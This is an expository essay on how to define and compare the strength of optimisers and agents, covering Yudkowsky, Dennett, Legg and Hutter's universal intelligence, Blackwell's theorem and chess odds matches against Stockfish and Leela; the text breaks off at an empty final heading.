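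William James (1918), in *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1890, proposes testing whether something changes its path to reach a fixed end when an obstacle is in the way. Iron filings fly towards a magnet and stick to it, but if you cover the magnet with a card, they press against the card for ever and never find their way round it. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if somebody builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another route. Similarly, air bubbles rising through water will stay under an upturned jar, while a frog in the same place will swim down and escape round the rim. The filings and bubbles follow a fixed path, which may or may not reach the end.

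James took this as the mark of a mind, though some of the experiments he describes cast doubt on that. Physiologists put acid on the right knee of a headless frog, and its right foot wiped the acid off. When they amputated that foot, the frog often used its left foot instead. James's contemporaries Pflüger and Lewes argued that mere machinery would only have waved the stump about, so the frog's spinal cord must be acting for a purpose. James left open whether they were right. The answer doesn't matter here, because an optimisation process need not think. Either way, a headless frog that can remove acid in two ways is an optimiser, though a very weak one.

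Yudkowsky proposed a similar test. He wrote that explaining a system by its goal is better than explaining it mechanically when we can disturb the system enough to lose track of its steps, but can still predict its final result within a narrow range. If a system works like a single chain of cause and effect, so that a disturbance at any point would make it end up somewhere else, there is no point in saying that it has a goal.

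Suppose the driver passes ten junctions with two possible turnings at each. A rival observer could describe her as a machine that follows a fixed list of ten turns, which takes 10 bits to specify, the same as the airport goal. On an ordinary day his description is better, because it also predicts her route. But if the city closes a different road every day and she keeps arriving by new routes, he has to send a new list each time, at up to 10 bits a day. The airport description still needs 0.07 bits for each arrival.

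Alex Flint, who works on AI safety, based a definition of optimisation on this idea in 2020. He says a system optimises if it tends to reach a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting states, even when something disturbs it on the way. We can test this by disturbing the system and checking whether it still reaches a target state. Flint applies the definition to whole systems, such as builders together with the house they are building, so we don't have to decide first which part is the agent. A ball in a bowl passes his test because it rolls back to the bottom after a push, but it would fail James's test if we put a card in its way.

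These tests require more than a correct forecast of the outcome. An observer can forecast where iron filings and trams will end up without assuming they have goals. But if he believes that the driver is aiming for the airport, he should also expect her to arrive when her usual road is closed. This gives us another way to compare strength, because two drivers who both arrive every day on clear roads may differ greatly in how often they arrive once the city closes some bridges.

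### Treating something as an agent

Dennett's approach starts from the observer's choice of method. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what a system will do:

- From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to what we know about its materials and surroundings.
- From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed. This is how we know when an alarm clock will ring, whether it contains springs or silicon chips.
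- From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act accordingly.

The intentional stance lets us predict actions as well as results. Dennett's example is the prediction that a chess computer will not take your knight, because it knows that this would lead to the loss of its rook. He estimates in *Real Patterns* that the stance can usually rule out only 90% of a chess opponent's legal moves, which leaves about three in a typical position.

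It also allows for mistaken beliefs, such as those of the friend who hasn't heard that the motorway is closed. Neither a bare forecast of the outcome nor Demski's Vingean agency uses the agent's beliefs.

Dennett's *The intentional stance* describes a predicting contest between a human and a Martian who is extremely good at physics. They both watch Mrs Gardner answer her telephone and learn that her husband will be home within the hour. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside. Like the passenger on the way to the airport, he doesn't need to know the car's route or where it is now. The Martian can make the same prediction only by working through an enormous amount of physics.

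For Dennett, a system has beliefs if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in great detail. He finds uses for the stance almost everywhere. He recommends planting apple trees that are "particularly cautious about concluding that it is spring", and recalls an electrician who protected his water pump by reasoning about what lightning wants. Yudkowsky is stricter, because he also requires that no better description leaves out the goal. The design stance works just as well for a thermostat, since we can say that it turns the boiler off at 20°C, but nobody has an equally good substitute for saying that Kasparov is trying to win.

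### A machine on an alien planet

Sometimes we seem to recognise good design without knowing what it is for. In *Recognizing Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines landing on an alien planet and finding a metal machine. He has no idea what it does, but its gears mesh perfectly and its flexible superconducting cables carry huge currents at high temperatures. It seems obvious that somebody designed it, though he can't compare its results with any goal.

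He explains that many different goals lead to the same smaller problems. Whatever you want to use electricity for, you may well have to move it, and a superconductor does this extremely well. Gears transmit force, and hard metal keeps its shape, which helps anyone whose goal stays the same over time. An observer can judge how well the machine solves these problems without knowing its final purpose. Arbital adds that we may be surer of an agent's methods than of its goals.

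The observer still has to assume something about the goals. If the aliens wanted something new and random at every time and place, durable metal would be no use to them, and they would be as likely to make a cloud of dust as a machine. Yudkowsky assumes only that their goals have some regularity. If he saw them making cheesecakes repeatedly in many places, he would conclude that they liked cheesecake, rather than that it was a coincidence.

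Several readers were unconvinced. One thought this was close to the theologian William Paley's argument that living things, like watches, must have a designer. Another replied that Paley was right to notice how well living things work, and that his only mistake was to conclude that God had made them. But natural selection is a real difficulty here because, as a further reader pointed out, it has produced gears, electrical generators and gleaming surfaces without any intelligence. The machine is therefore good evidence of an optimisation process, but the observer needs to know more before he can say that the process was a mind.

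He also needs to know what the planet produces by itself. One reader compared a heap of mud with a salt crystal in the shape of a perfect dodecahedron. The mud is far more complicated, but the crystal is better evidence of design because salt naturally forms cubes. Another reader objected that a bomb is built to fly apart, so we can't call something badly made just because it doesn't last. Yudkowsky allows for this in his essay, since he doesn't claim that every possible agent would want durable parts.

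Using solved problems to compare strength is riskier. Suppose we find a second machine, with copper cables. Its makers may not have known how to make superconductors, or they may have known and decided that copper was cheap and good enough. We therefore can't conclude from the copper that they were unable to solve the hard problem that the first machine's makers solved.

### Does agency depend on the observer?

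Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that we can't say whether something is an agent until we have made several choices, which they call a reference frame. They start from a common definition of an agent as a system that has a boundary between itself and its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these features depends on a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to future work.

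A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C illustrates the problem of identifying an agent's goal. We can say that its goal is to set the room to 20°C. We can even say that a rock's goal is to convince everyone that it is a rock. Computer scientists who infer goals from behaviour have long known of an extreme case, in which every outcome is worth zero to the agent. This goal fits any behaviour, because no action leads to a worse outcome than any other.

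Hanson's objection therefore has two versions. The critic can choose a goal so specific that stating it takes as many bits as it saves, as with the 30 coin tosses, or one so undemanding that it rules out nothing. The zero goal takes few bits to state, but it never shortens a report of what happened. It also gives every process an optimisation power of 0 bits, because every possible outcome is at least as good as the actual one.

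Calling the choice of frame arbitrary, as Abel and colleagues do, seems too strong for goals. Following Dennett, they mention that we might choose frames by how well they help us predict and explain, and comparing message lengths is one way to do this. After 20 arrivals, the message is over 100 bits shorter with the goal "heads for the airport" than with the zero goal.

The frame we choose may affect only whether we say that an agent adapts, not how we expect it to behave. A program that always makes the same move in the same position, such as a fixed copy of KataGo, adapts in the sense that it responds to its opponent, but the rule it follows never changes. Whether or not we call this adapting, we should expect the program to respond to each new move and to keep falling for a trick that has already beaten it.

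Where we draw the boundary between the agent and its surroundings matters more. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person uses a stick, and we can count the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings. At the 2010 Chess Olympiad, a player cheated with the help of an accomplice, and his moves were far stronger in those games than in his others. If we draw the boundary around the player, his accomplice and their source of moves, the agent is much stronger than if we draw it around the player alone.

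This doesn't make strength a matter of opinion. A car's speed also depends on whether we measure it from the road or from another moving car, but once we have chosen, we can still get the answer wrong. Dennett similarly argues that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing it item by item, whether or not anybody has thought of that description. Creatures with other senses or interests might notice different patterns from the ones we do, but all of them would be there. Anyone who bet on the Olympiad player at odds based on the games in which he had help would probably have lost money once he had to play without it.

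## Can one agent be stronger in general?

Deep Blue could beat Kasparov at chess, but it couldn't drive a car. Asked which of the two was the stronger optimiser, most people would want to know "at what?" Yet people also compare agents without a particular task in mind, as when they believe that a human is more capable than a beaver, or that one job applicant is cleverer than another. These beliefs imply success at tasks that nobody has named yet, so it is less clear which observations would count against them.

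Yudkowsky ends *Measuring Optimization Power* by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". This takes more than power in a single domain, which he measures in bits. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can build what the other does. A human who has watched both might build a dam with a honeycomb structure to make it stronger.

If an optimiser works in only one domain, an opponent can beat it by stepping outside that domain. Yudkowsky's example is a tiger that follows you if you run and waits below if you climb a tree, but has no defence against poisoned meat. Similarly, if the rules had let Kasparov win by any means, he could have kicked Deep Blue off the table. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter note in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that if the rules of chess were changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless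 until its programmers adapted it.

Yudkowsky added the word "efficient" to his definition of intelligence because he didn't want it to make natural selection look as intelligent as people. Natural selection works across domains, because it can improve anything that affects reproduction, and it produced both the bee and the beaver. But it has to try out each change on living organisms. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that human engineers with the same 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would have made far better products.

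### Wealth and computing power

A reader, apparently Robin Hanson, objected that wealth and power also allow people to achieve unlikely goals. Another reader replied that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, since anyone who buys an iPhone benefits from its engineers' intelligence. This explains the iPhone example, but somebody who inherits an oil well can also do many things that a cleverer person can't.

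Yudkowsky's first answer was to divide an agent's optimisation power by the resources it used. Hanson thought this made little sense and suggested using a production function from economics, which gives a system's output for each combination of inputs. One can then calculate how much the output rises when a single input increases.

Yudkowsky accepted that dividing optimisation by the computation used was too crude. Suppose one mind achieves 40 bits of optimisation with a trillion calculations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion calculations, but he thinks the second is probably the better design. A random search would need about a trillion times as many tries to reach an 80-bit result as a 40-bit one, while the second mind needed only twice as many calculations as the first.

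He was not convinced that economics could do better. Economists can add up different inputs using market prices, but people set those prices, and if a society's hedge funds are stupid, its valuations will be too. This makes prices a poor tool for measuring how smart a whole economy is. It is also hard to work out the value of resources by watching how an agent trades them. If it treats two processors as worth one unit of memory, a unit of memory may really be twice as valuable as a processor, or the agent may be only half as good at using processors.

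In the end, Yudkowsky said he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. This leaves some pairs unranked. A reader pointed out that minds differ in how well they use extra resources, so one program might be better on a small computer and another on a large one.

Legg and Hutter think resources don't belong in the definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they write, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They consider efficiency important, but as a separate quality.

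Whether we should count A's resources when we judge it stronger than B depends on what we want to forecast. To predict what A will achieve with what it has, we count a fortune or a huge computer in full. To predict how A would do after losing the fortune, we have to leave the fortune out. For programs, we can settle the matter by fixing the hardware. *Space Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) defines the best agent as the one with the highest average score among those that can run on a given machine. If a program takes too long to choose an action, it may get a default one instead.

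### An average over every environment

An average score requires a list of tasks and a weight for each. Legg and Hutter proposed a list that includes every task a computer could set. They define the universal intelligence of an agent as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, which they treat as a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, given everything that has happened so far.
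- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle. It is a rule that gives the probability of what the agent will observe next and how much reward it will get.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some chosen computer, called the reference machine.
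- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's overall score.

The formula has no separate symbol for the goal, because each environment contains its own goal in the way it hands out rewards.

Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They followed Occam's razor and favoured simple ones, halving an environment's weight for each additional bit of complexity. For example, an intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a complicated formula fits the first four numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter also imagine a questioner who hands you $10 whenever you answer "yes". After twelve rounds, "yes" is the intelligent answer, even if the questioner has secretly decided to shoot anybody who gives it in the thirteenth. A person not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might survive by luck, but would do badly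 on average.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some merit, because we can agree that 10 is the best guess without agreeing that the simplest puzzles should dominate a measure of ability.

Suppose the only two environments were chess and a two-button game that rewards the player only for pressing a different button from last time. A specialist is excellent at chess and poor at the button game, and a general learner is the reverse. The last two columns give each agent's universal intelligence with two different reference machines.

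| | Reward in chess | Reward in button game | Button game 3 bits, chess 6 bits | Chess 3 bits, button game 6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.039 | 0.116 |
| Learner | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.077 | 0.022 |

In the third column, for example, the specialist scores 0.2/8 + 0.9/64 = 0.039. The learner ranks higher with the first machine and the specialist ranks higher with the second, although neither agent's play changes. The specialist's lead in chess is twice the learner's lead in the button game, so the learner scores higher overall whenever the button game is more than one bit simpler than chess.

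On any ordinary computer, the rules of chess are far more than three bits longer than the rules of the button game. If the difference were 100 bits, chess would have less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the button game's effect on the score. Legg and Hutter therefore rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that only keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation.

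Legg and Hutter rank more capable programs above the basic one. The basic program can't solve the button game because its table doesn't include its own previous action, but a program that remembers two steps can. Neither program does well in a playground where the agent can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward or climb it for no reward. Sliding down on the next turn gives a reward sixteen times as large as resting, so a program that looks two steps ahead will climb. Legg and Hutter expect the longer memory to help in general, but it also requires a bigger table, so the program may learn more slowly in environments where only the latest observation matters.

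AIXI, a hypothetical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest score. It considers every computable environment it might be in, weights them as in the formula, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI or calculate K exactly, so Legg and Hutter suggest estimating an agent's score from a sample of environments.

### Who chooses the reference machine?

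Changing the reference machine usually does little harm in the theory of complexity. A program for one machine will run on another if we add a translator, so the two measures of length differ by at most the length of the translators. If we use Kolmogorov complexity to predict a sequence, a poor choice of machine adds only a limited number of mistakes. Legg and Hutter knew that the choice could change their ranking of agents, but they expected it to matter little for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machine was simple.

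Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of reference machine can matter. They describe an environment in which the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", where the reward is always 1, or to "hell", where it is always 0. We can choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. An agent then scores above 0.999 if its first action leads to heaven and below 0.001 if it leads to hell, however well it does in other environments.

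Even AIXI can fail this test. Leike and Hutter take a version of AIXI built for one reference machine, find its first action, and choose a second machine that gives nearly all the weight to an environment where that action leads to hell. AIXI's score on the second machine can be as close to zero as we like, while any agent that takes a different first action scores close to 1. They also prove that any agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, gets almost the highest possible score on some reference machine.

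A predictor loses one point for a mistaken prediction and can learn from the mistake, but an agent that has gone to hell can't use what it learns there. An agent that strongly expects an action to lead to hell will also never try it, so it won't find out if the action is safe. An agent's initial assumptions can therefore affect its results for ever.

Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and suggest that their results could guide a search for natural ones. One idea is to count a machine as natural only if it and some standard machine can each imitate the other with a short translator. But somebody would still have to choose the standard machine. An earlier attempt looked for the most natural machine by considering how easily all machines imitate one another, but it failed because the calculation has no stable answer.

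These results rule out a single ranking that holds for every reference machine. They don't show that switching from one ordinary programming language to another would change whether a good learner ranks above an agent that acts at random. An observer who thinks that A is stronger in general can still make a testable claim by saying which tasks count and how much. For an employer comparing two applicants, the tasks that come up at work are more useful to consider than all computable environments.

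### One goal that is hard to match

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, has proposed a measure that doesn't average over goals. It looks for a single goal, together with a single set of beliefs about the world, for which the agent's success is hard to match. An agent has goal-directed intelligence of at least *g* if we can find a utility function U and a set of beliefs ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well satisfies:

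C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g

Here C is complexity in bits. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between ζ and a standard set of initial beliefs, ζ₀, so it is large if we have to credit the agent with peculiar beliefs. Suppose the simplest program that can match some agent takes 50,000 bits, the agent's goal takes 2,000 and its beliefs take 3,000. The agent's goal-directed intelligence is then at least 45,000 bits.

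Like message length, this deals with made-up goals, because a goal of doing exactly what the agent did would take so many bits to state that nothing would be left for *g*. Kosoy notes that if we hold the goal and the beliefs fixed, *g* is essentially Yudkowsky's optimisation power, with policies in place of outcomes and a default that makes complicated policies less likely.

A specialist can score highly on Kosoy's measure but very low on Legg and Hutter's. Deep Blue's score on Kosoy's measure is hard to estimate, because it would depend on how much weight C gives to computing time. A short program that searched every possible game would play better chess than Deep Blue, but it would take far too long to choose its first move. Two agents with equally high scores may also have quite different goals, and then we can't use the scores to predict which would do better at a third goal.

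### Does every strength come with an equal weakness?

Some critics think no agent can be better than another in general, because of the "no free lunch" theorems that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorems show that if we average over every possible way of assigning values to options, all methods of searching for good options do equally well after the same number of tries, as long as they never try an option twice.

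Suppose Anna and Ben search separate but identical rows of three boxes. Each box may contain a prize, and each searcher may open two boxes. Anna opens box 1. If she finds a prize, she opens box 2, and otherwise she opens box 3. Ben also starts with box 1, but he opens box 3 after finding a prize and box 2 after finding nothing. If all eight possible arrangements of prizes are equally likely, the searchers learn nothing about the other boxes from opening box 1, so it doesn't matter which one they open next. The table compares this with two worlds in which they do learn something about box 2 from opening box 1.

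| Arrangements | Anna's average prizes | Ben's average prizes |
|---|---|---|
| All eight equally likely | 1 | 1 |
| Boxes 1 and 2 always match | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Boxes 1 and 2 never match | 0.75 | 1.25 |

The first row is the average of the other two. Ben's method is as good as Anna's only if we think a world where the boxes differ is as likely as one where they match. After seeing a few rows of boxes in which the first two match, we would have good reason to bet on Anna.

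Yudkowsky makes the same point about universes. He says the vast majority of possible universes are completely disordered, so nothing an agent learns in them is useful later. Humans can't optimise in those universes, but they can learn about many parts of an orderly one. Legg and Hutter reply to the critics that the theorems don't apply to universal intelligence, because it doesn't weight all environments equally. They accept that some other theorem might limit how intelligent a computable agent can be, but know of none.

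The theorems also don't cover every kind of contest. In 2005, Wolpert and Macready showed that when programs train against one another to produce a champion, some training methods are better than others even on average over all possible games.

### At least as good at everything

We could avoid choosing weights by saying that A is stronger than B only if A does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter proved that if we include all computable environments, no agent is stronger than any other in this sense. For any two agents that would act differently in some situation, there is an environment that leads to that situation, then gives rewards for ever after the first agent's action and punishments for ever after any other. Even an agent that does nothing does better than other agents in some environments.

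The comparison becomes more useful if we look only at how much two agents know. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell studied problems in which someone receives a signal about which of several states the world is in, then chooses an action whose payoff depends on the state. He proved that one source of signals is at least as good as another for every such problem if and only if we could imitate the second by adding random noise to the first.

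Suppose a driver has to choose between the motorway to the airport, which is equally likely to be clear or jammed, and a slower back road. Whether the motorway is clear or jammed, one traffic report is right 90% of the time and another is right 70%. If we reverse a quarter of the first report's forecasts at random, it is right 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of the time, just like the second. Anyone who has the first report could do this and then drive exactly as a user of the second would, so the first can't be worse. The harder half of Blackwell's theorem is that when one source can't be used to imitate another in this way, there is always some decision for which the other source is better.

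A third report never misses a jam but also announces one on half of the days when the road is clear. The table shows the driver's average loss from mistakes if she makes the best use of each report. Taking the back road when the motorway is clear is always a loss of 1.

| Report | If driving into a jam costs 1 | If driving into a jam costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Right 70% of the time | 0.30 | 0.50 |
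| Right 90% of the time | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Never misses a jam | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The 90% report is at least as good as the 70% report in both columns, as the theorem requires. But it can't be ranked against the third report, because which of them is better depends on how much a jam matters. The 90% report is better when a jam matters little. When a jam means a missed flight, a 10% chance of one is too high, so the driver takes the back road whatever the 90% report forecasts. The third report is then better for her, because she can rely on it when it forecasts a clear road, even though it is right only 75% of the time overall.

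Most real pairs of agents are probably like the last two reports. Alice, who knew everything Bob knew, ranks at least as high as him in Blackwell's order, because she could always ignore her extra information. But if a passenger has read that the motorway is closed and his friend knows the back streets, neither ranks above the other. Blackwell also assumes that people make the best possible use of their signals. Two chess players see the same board, so their information counts as equal under his theorem, even though one can work out far more from it.

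### Letting somebody else decide

A passenger who isn't sure how he compares with the driver still has to decide whether to let her choose the route. Philosophers study this choice as a question of deference. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) proposes that deferring to an expert means being willing to let her opinions settle any decision, whatever the options and the stakes.

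They proved that you should be willing to do this exactly when your opinions meet a condition they call Total Trust. Your opinions meet it if, for any quantity, such as the length of a journey or the payoff from a bet, learning that the expert's estimate is at least some number would make your own estimate at least that number too. Total Trust is equivalent to expecting her estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

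Total Trust allows for experts who are unsure what their own opinions are. Under an older principle, you adopt an expert's exact opinions once you learn them. This doesn't work if she is unsure what her opinions are, because after learning them you are surer than she is of what they are.

The condition is still hard to meet. Suppose a friend's traffic forecasts are right 90% of the time, but he is always 99% sure of them. If taking a jammed motorway and avoiding a clear one each carry a loss of 1, letting him choose the road gives an average loss of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for guessing. But if driving into a jam carries a loss of 20, he will still take the motorway whenever he thinks it is clear, and the average loss rises to 1.05. You would do better to take the back road every time.

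You could still ask him for his forecast and make the decision yourself, allowing for his overconfidence. His forecasts contain the same information as the 90% report, so they rank above the 70% report in Blackwell's order. A friend who was right only 70% of the time, and knew it, would know less about the traffic, but you could safely let her choose the road at either cost.

Dorst and colleagues' condition concerns only the expert's beliefs, and assumes that those beliefs will guide a choice based on your preferences. A driver who wanted you to miss your flight might have perfectly accurate beliefs about the traffic and still take you the wrong way.

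## When does the stronger agent fail to win?

A driver who wants you to catch your flight and knows all about the traffic may still fail to get you there on time, because a lorry overturns in front of her or you left too late. To predict that the stronger agent will win, an observer must also believe that skill can affect the result and will outweigh luck and any advantage the other side starts with.

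Some games leave no room for greater skill. At noughts and crosses, even a superintelligent machine could only draw with a careful child. Nobody can predict the next number on a fair roulette wheel better than chance, so every way of choosing a number wins equally often. If the wheel has 37 pockets and pays 35 to 1, each bet on a number loses 2.7% of the stake on average, whoever makes it, so a cleverer gambler can do better only by not betting.

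Small changes to either game make skill matter again. Suppose your opponent at noughts and crosses replies at random. If you start in a corner, seven of the eight possible replies lose to correct play, all except the centre. If you start in the centre, only four of the eight lose. The corner is therefore the better opening against this opponent, although both openings lead to a draw with perfect play. Roulette is fair only as long as gamblers can't predict where the ball will land. In 1961, the mathematicians Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon used a hidden computer in Las Vegas to time the ball and the wheel, and so predicted the result better than chance.

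### When chance settles most games

Suppose a coin toss settles 80% of the games between two players, and skill settles the rest. A perfect player wins half of the first group and all of the second, or 40% + 20% = 60% of all games. The Elo formula translates that win rate into a lead of only 70 points, the same lead that Mr Humman granted the visiting master.

| Games settled by a coin toss | Perfect player wins | Apparent rating lead |
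|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | no limit |
| 20% | 90% | 382 points |
| 50% | 75% | 191 points |
| 80% | 60% | 70 points |
| 95% | 52.5% | 17 points |

A small rating gap in a game of luck can therefore hide a huge gap in skill. Luck also means that rating gaps don't add up correctly. If Anna beats Ben in every game that skill settles, Ben does the same to Carla, and each lead is 70 points, the combined lead of 140 points should give Anna a 69% score against Carla, but she can't score more than the 60% she already gets against Ben.

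The stronger player is more likely to come out ahead over more games. If the perfect player has a 60% chance of winning each game, she wins a best-of-nine match 73% of the time, and after 100 games she is ahead 97% of the time.

Upsets happen even in chess, where the rules involve no chance. A young Thai player rated 1858, Pakornnarong Liukasemsarn, beat the elite grandmaster Andrey Esipenko at the Asian Esports Chess Cup, according to ChessBase's *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM* (2026). If we take 2700 as a typical rating for such a grandmaster, the Elo formula gives the younger player an expected score of 0.8%. If we treat that as his chance of winning, the chance of at least one upset in a hundred such games is 54%. A young player's rating may also lag behind his real strength, and journalists don't write about games the favourite wins. So this game is only weak evidence that Liukasemsarn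 is nearly as strong as Esipenko.

### An amateur with an extra queen

In an odds game, the stronger side starts with a handicap, such as a missing knight. Chess players have long used odds to make uneven games enjoyable. We can also use odds to study how large an advantage in resources cancels an advantage in skill.

A blogger, titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tried this in 2023 against Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess engines. He estimated his own rating at about 1100 and gave Stockfish's as 3549. At those ratings he would have about one chance in 1.3 million of winning an ordinary game. He then removed some of Stockfish's pieces:

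| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's results |
|---|---|
| Queen | lost only one game in ten |
| Two bishops | won about half |
| Rook | needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win |
| Knight | lost every game |

He tried to avoid obvious blunders and swapped pieces whenever he could. By the usual count, in which a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, he began the queen-odds games with 39 points against 30. After swapping all the knights and bishops, he would have 27 against 18. His lead would still be 9 points, but it would have grown from 30% to 50% of Stockfish's total, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces to set traps with.

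Stockfish's missing rook was much harder to exploit than its two missing bishops, although a rook is worth only one point less by the usual count. A rook normally stays in its corner early in the game, so Stockfish was playing with almost equal forces while titotal still had many chances to make mistakes.

A handicap also helps a good player more than a weak one. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimated that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player around international master level, about 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose the advantage through mistakes. This is why titotal's father could beat him without a queen when titotal was a child.

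Critics objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. Its programmers designed it to win from level positions against other engines, not to recover from lost ones.

### A program built to give odds

Volunteers connected with Leela Chess Zero, the project that produces the engine Lc0, have since made versions for this purpose. At first they relied on a setting called contempt, which makes the engine treat its opponent as weaker than itself. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated that, with this setting and no queen, Lc0 would have a rapid rating of about 1800 on the website Lichess. titotal's rapid rating there was 1600, so he could expect to score about 24% against it, compared with about 90% against Stockfish. Both engines are far above any human in ordinary chess, and their ratings in ordinary chess don't reflect this difference.

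*One million games by LeelaOddsBots* reports that after about a year, people began to train neural networks for particular handicaps, and that these were much stronger. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) explains that the training consisted of knight-odds games between Leela and a program that imitates strong human players.

The table lists Leela's main matches against grandmasters. The times give each player's minutes for the whole game, then the seconds added after every move. Games of about three minutes are called blitz, and one-minute games are called bullet.

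| Opponent | Approximate rating | Date | Handicap | Time | Score (Leela first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara | 2670 | March 2024 | Knight | mostly 3+2 | 3–7 |
| Aleksandr Lenderman | 2500 | 2024 | Knight | 15+10 | 15–3 |
| Awonder Liang | 2670 | December 2024 | Knight | mostly 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 |
| Joel Benjamin | 2470 | January 2025 | Knight | 60+30 | 3.5–4.5 |
| Fabiano Caruana | 2800 | January 2025 | Knight | 3+2 | 8.5–0.5 |
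| Hikaru Nakamura | 2800 | 2025 | Knight | blitz | 14–2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | 2800 | mid-2025 | Rook | 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | 2800 | 2025 | Queen | bullet | drawn |

The special network seems to explain why Leela did better against Liang than against Navara. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) notes that the two men had almost the same rating. In the 3+2 games alone, Leela scored 25% against Navara and 80% against Liang, an improvement of about 430 rating points. Sixteen games are too few to estimate the improvement precisely, but the later results also suggest that there was one.

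Benjamin, who had advised IBM for Deep Blue's 1997 match, played the first knight-odds match in which the human had an hour for each game. He won the first two games. After the first day, the team let Leela examine 30,000 positions a move instead of 20,000, which took it about a second and a half. Leela won one of the remaining five games and drew the other four. Kaufman, who helps to run the project, wasn't sure whether the change in settings had helped or the better results were a coincidence. He gave these details in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, to which Blass (2025) also contributed.

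When Leela had more time, the blitz results became very one-sided. Kaufman reported in Blass's thread that it scored 137.5–2.5 at 3+2 against opponents rated 2600 to 2800 on Lichess. Even without a queen, Leela scored 81% in one-minute games against people with Lichess bullet ratings above 3000.

Nakamura's results against Leela were less lopsided as the handicap grew, though a rook helped him less than he had expected. Kaufman (2025) notes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura had the further advantage of playing White in eight of the fourteen rook-odds games. Leela also had a faster graphics card than in their knight-odds match, but Kaufman thought this helped only modestly.

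### Choosing moves that are hard to answer

An engine that assumes perfect replies has little basis for choosing a move after losing a queen, because every move loses against such replies. The move that delays the loss longest may lead to a simple ending that any club player can win.

Suppose Leela can swap queens or start a messy attack that gives up another pawn. After the swap, a human opponent will win 95% of the time. The attack is objectively worse, but the human finds the difficult moves needed to refute it only 60% of the time. If he loses whenever he fails to find them, attacking raises Leela's chances of winning from 5% to 40%. Against a perfect opponent, Leela would have no chance either way. A human could likewise do better with a losing move if his opponent was unlikely to find the refutation.

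Grandmaster Matthew Sadler wrote of the Navara match that in odds games, creating and keeping tension matters much more than playing the best moves. Leela often has to make its position even worse, for example by giving up two more pawns.

A contributor to Kaufman's thread described this as playing the "trickiest" move instead of the "strongest", and thought it would probably work less well against other engines. Kaufman disagreed, pointing out that a side with less material should avoid even swaps against any opponent, since it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. titotal's strategy applies the same reasoning to the side with more material. In the project's tests against programs trained on human games, the odds versions did far better than any normal engine.

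Like the program that learned to beat KataGo, Leela's networks exploit an opponent's mistakes. But that program learned to beat one engine and lost to human amateurs, while Leela's training prepared it for strong human players in general. According to a comment attributed to Kaufman and discussed in *Does Leela Odds bots know to play in a different way* (Restrepo, 2025), Leela ignores the opponent's identity and the clock, and assumes a fixed level of opponent for each handicap.

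Leela loses points against weaker players because it assumes they are good enough to hold their own. If the opening goes badly, it will therefore accept an early draw by repetition. Strong players tend to refuse the draw and play on, which gives Leela more chances to win. Someone forecasting its results needs to know both how well it plays and what it assumes about its opponents.

### Ninety minutes to think

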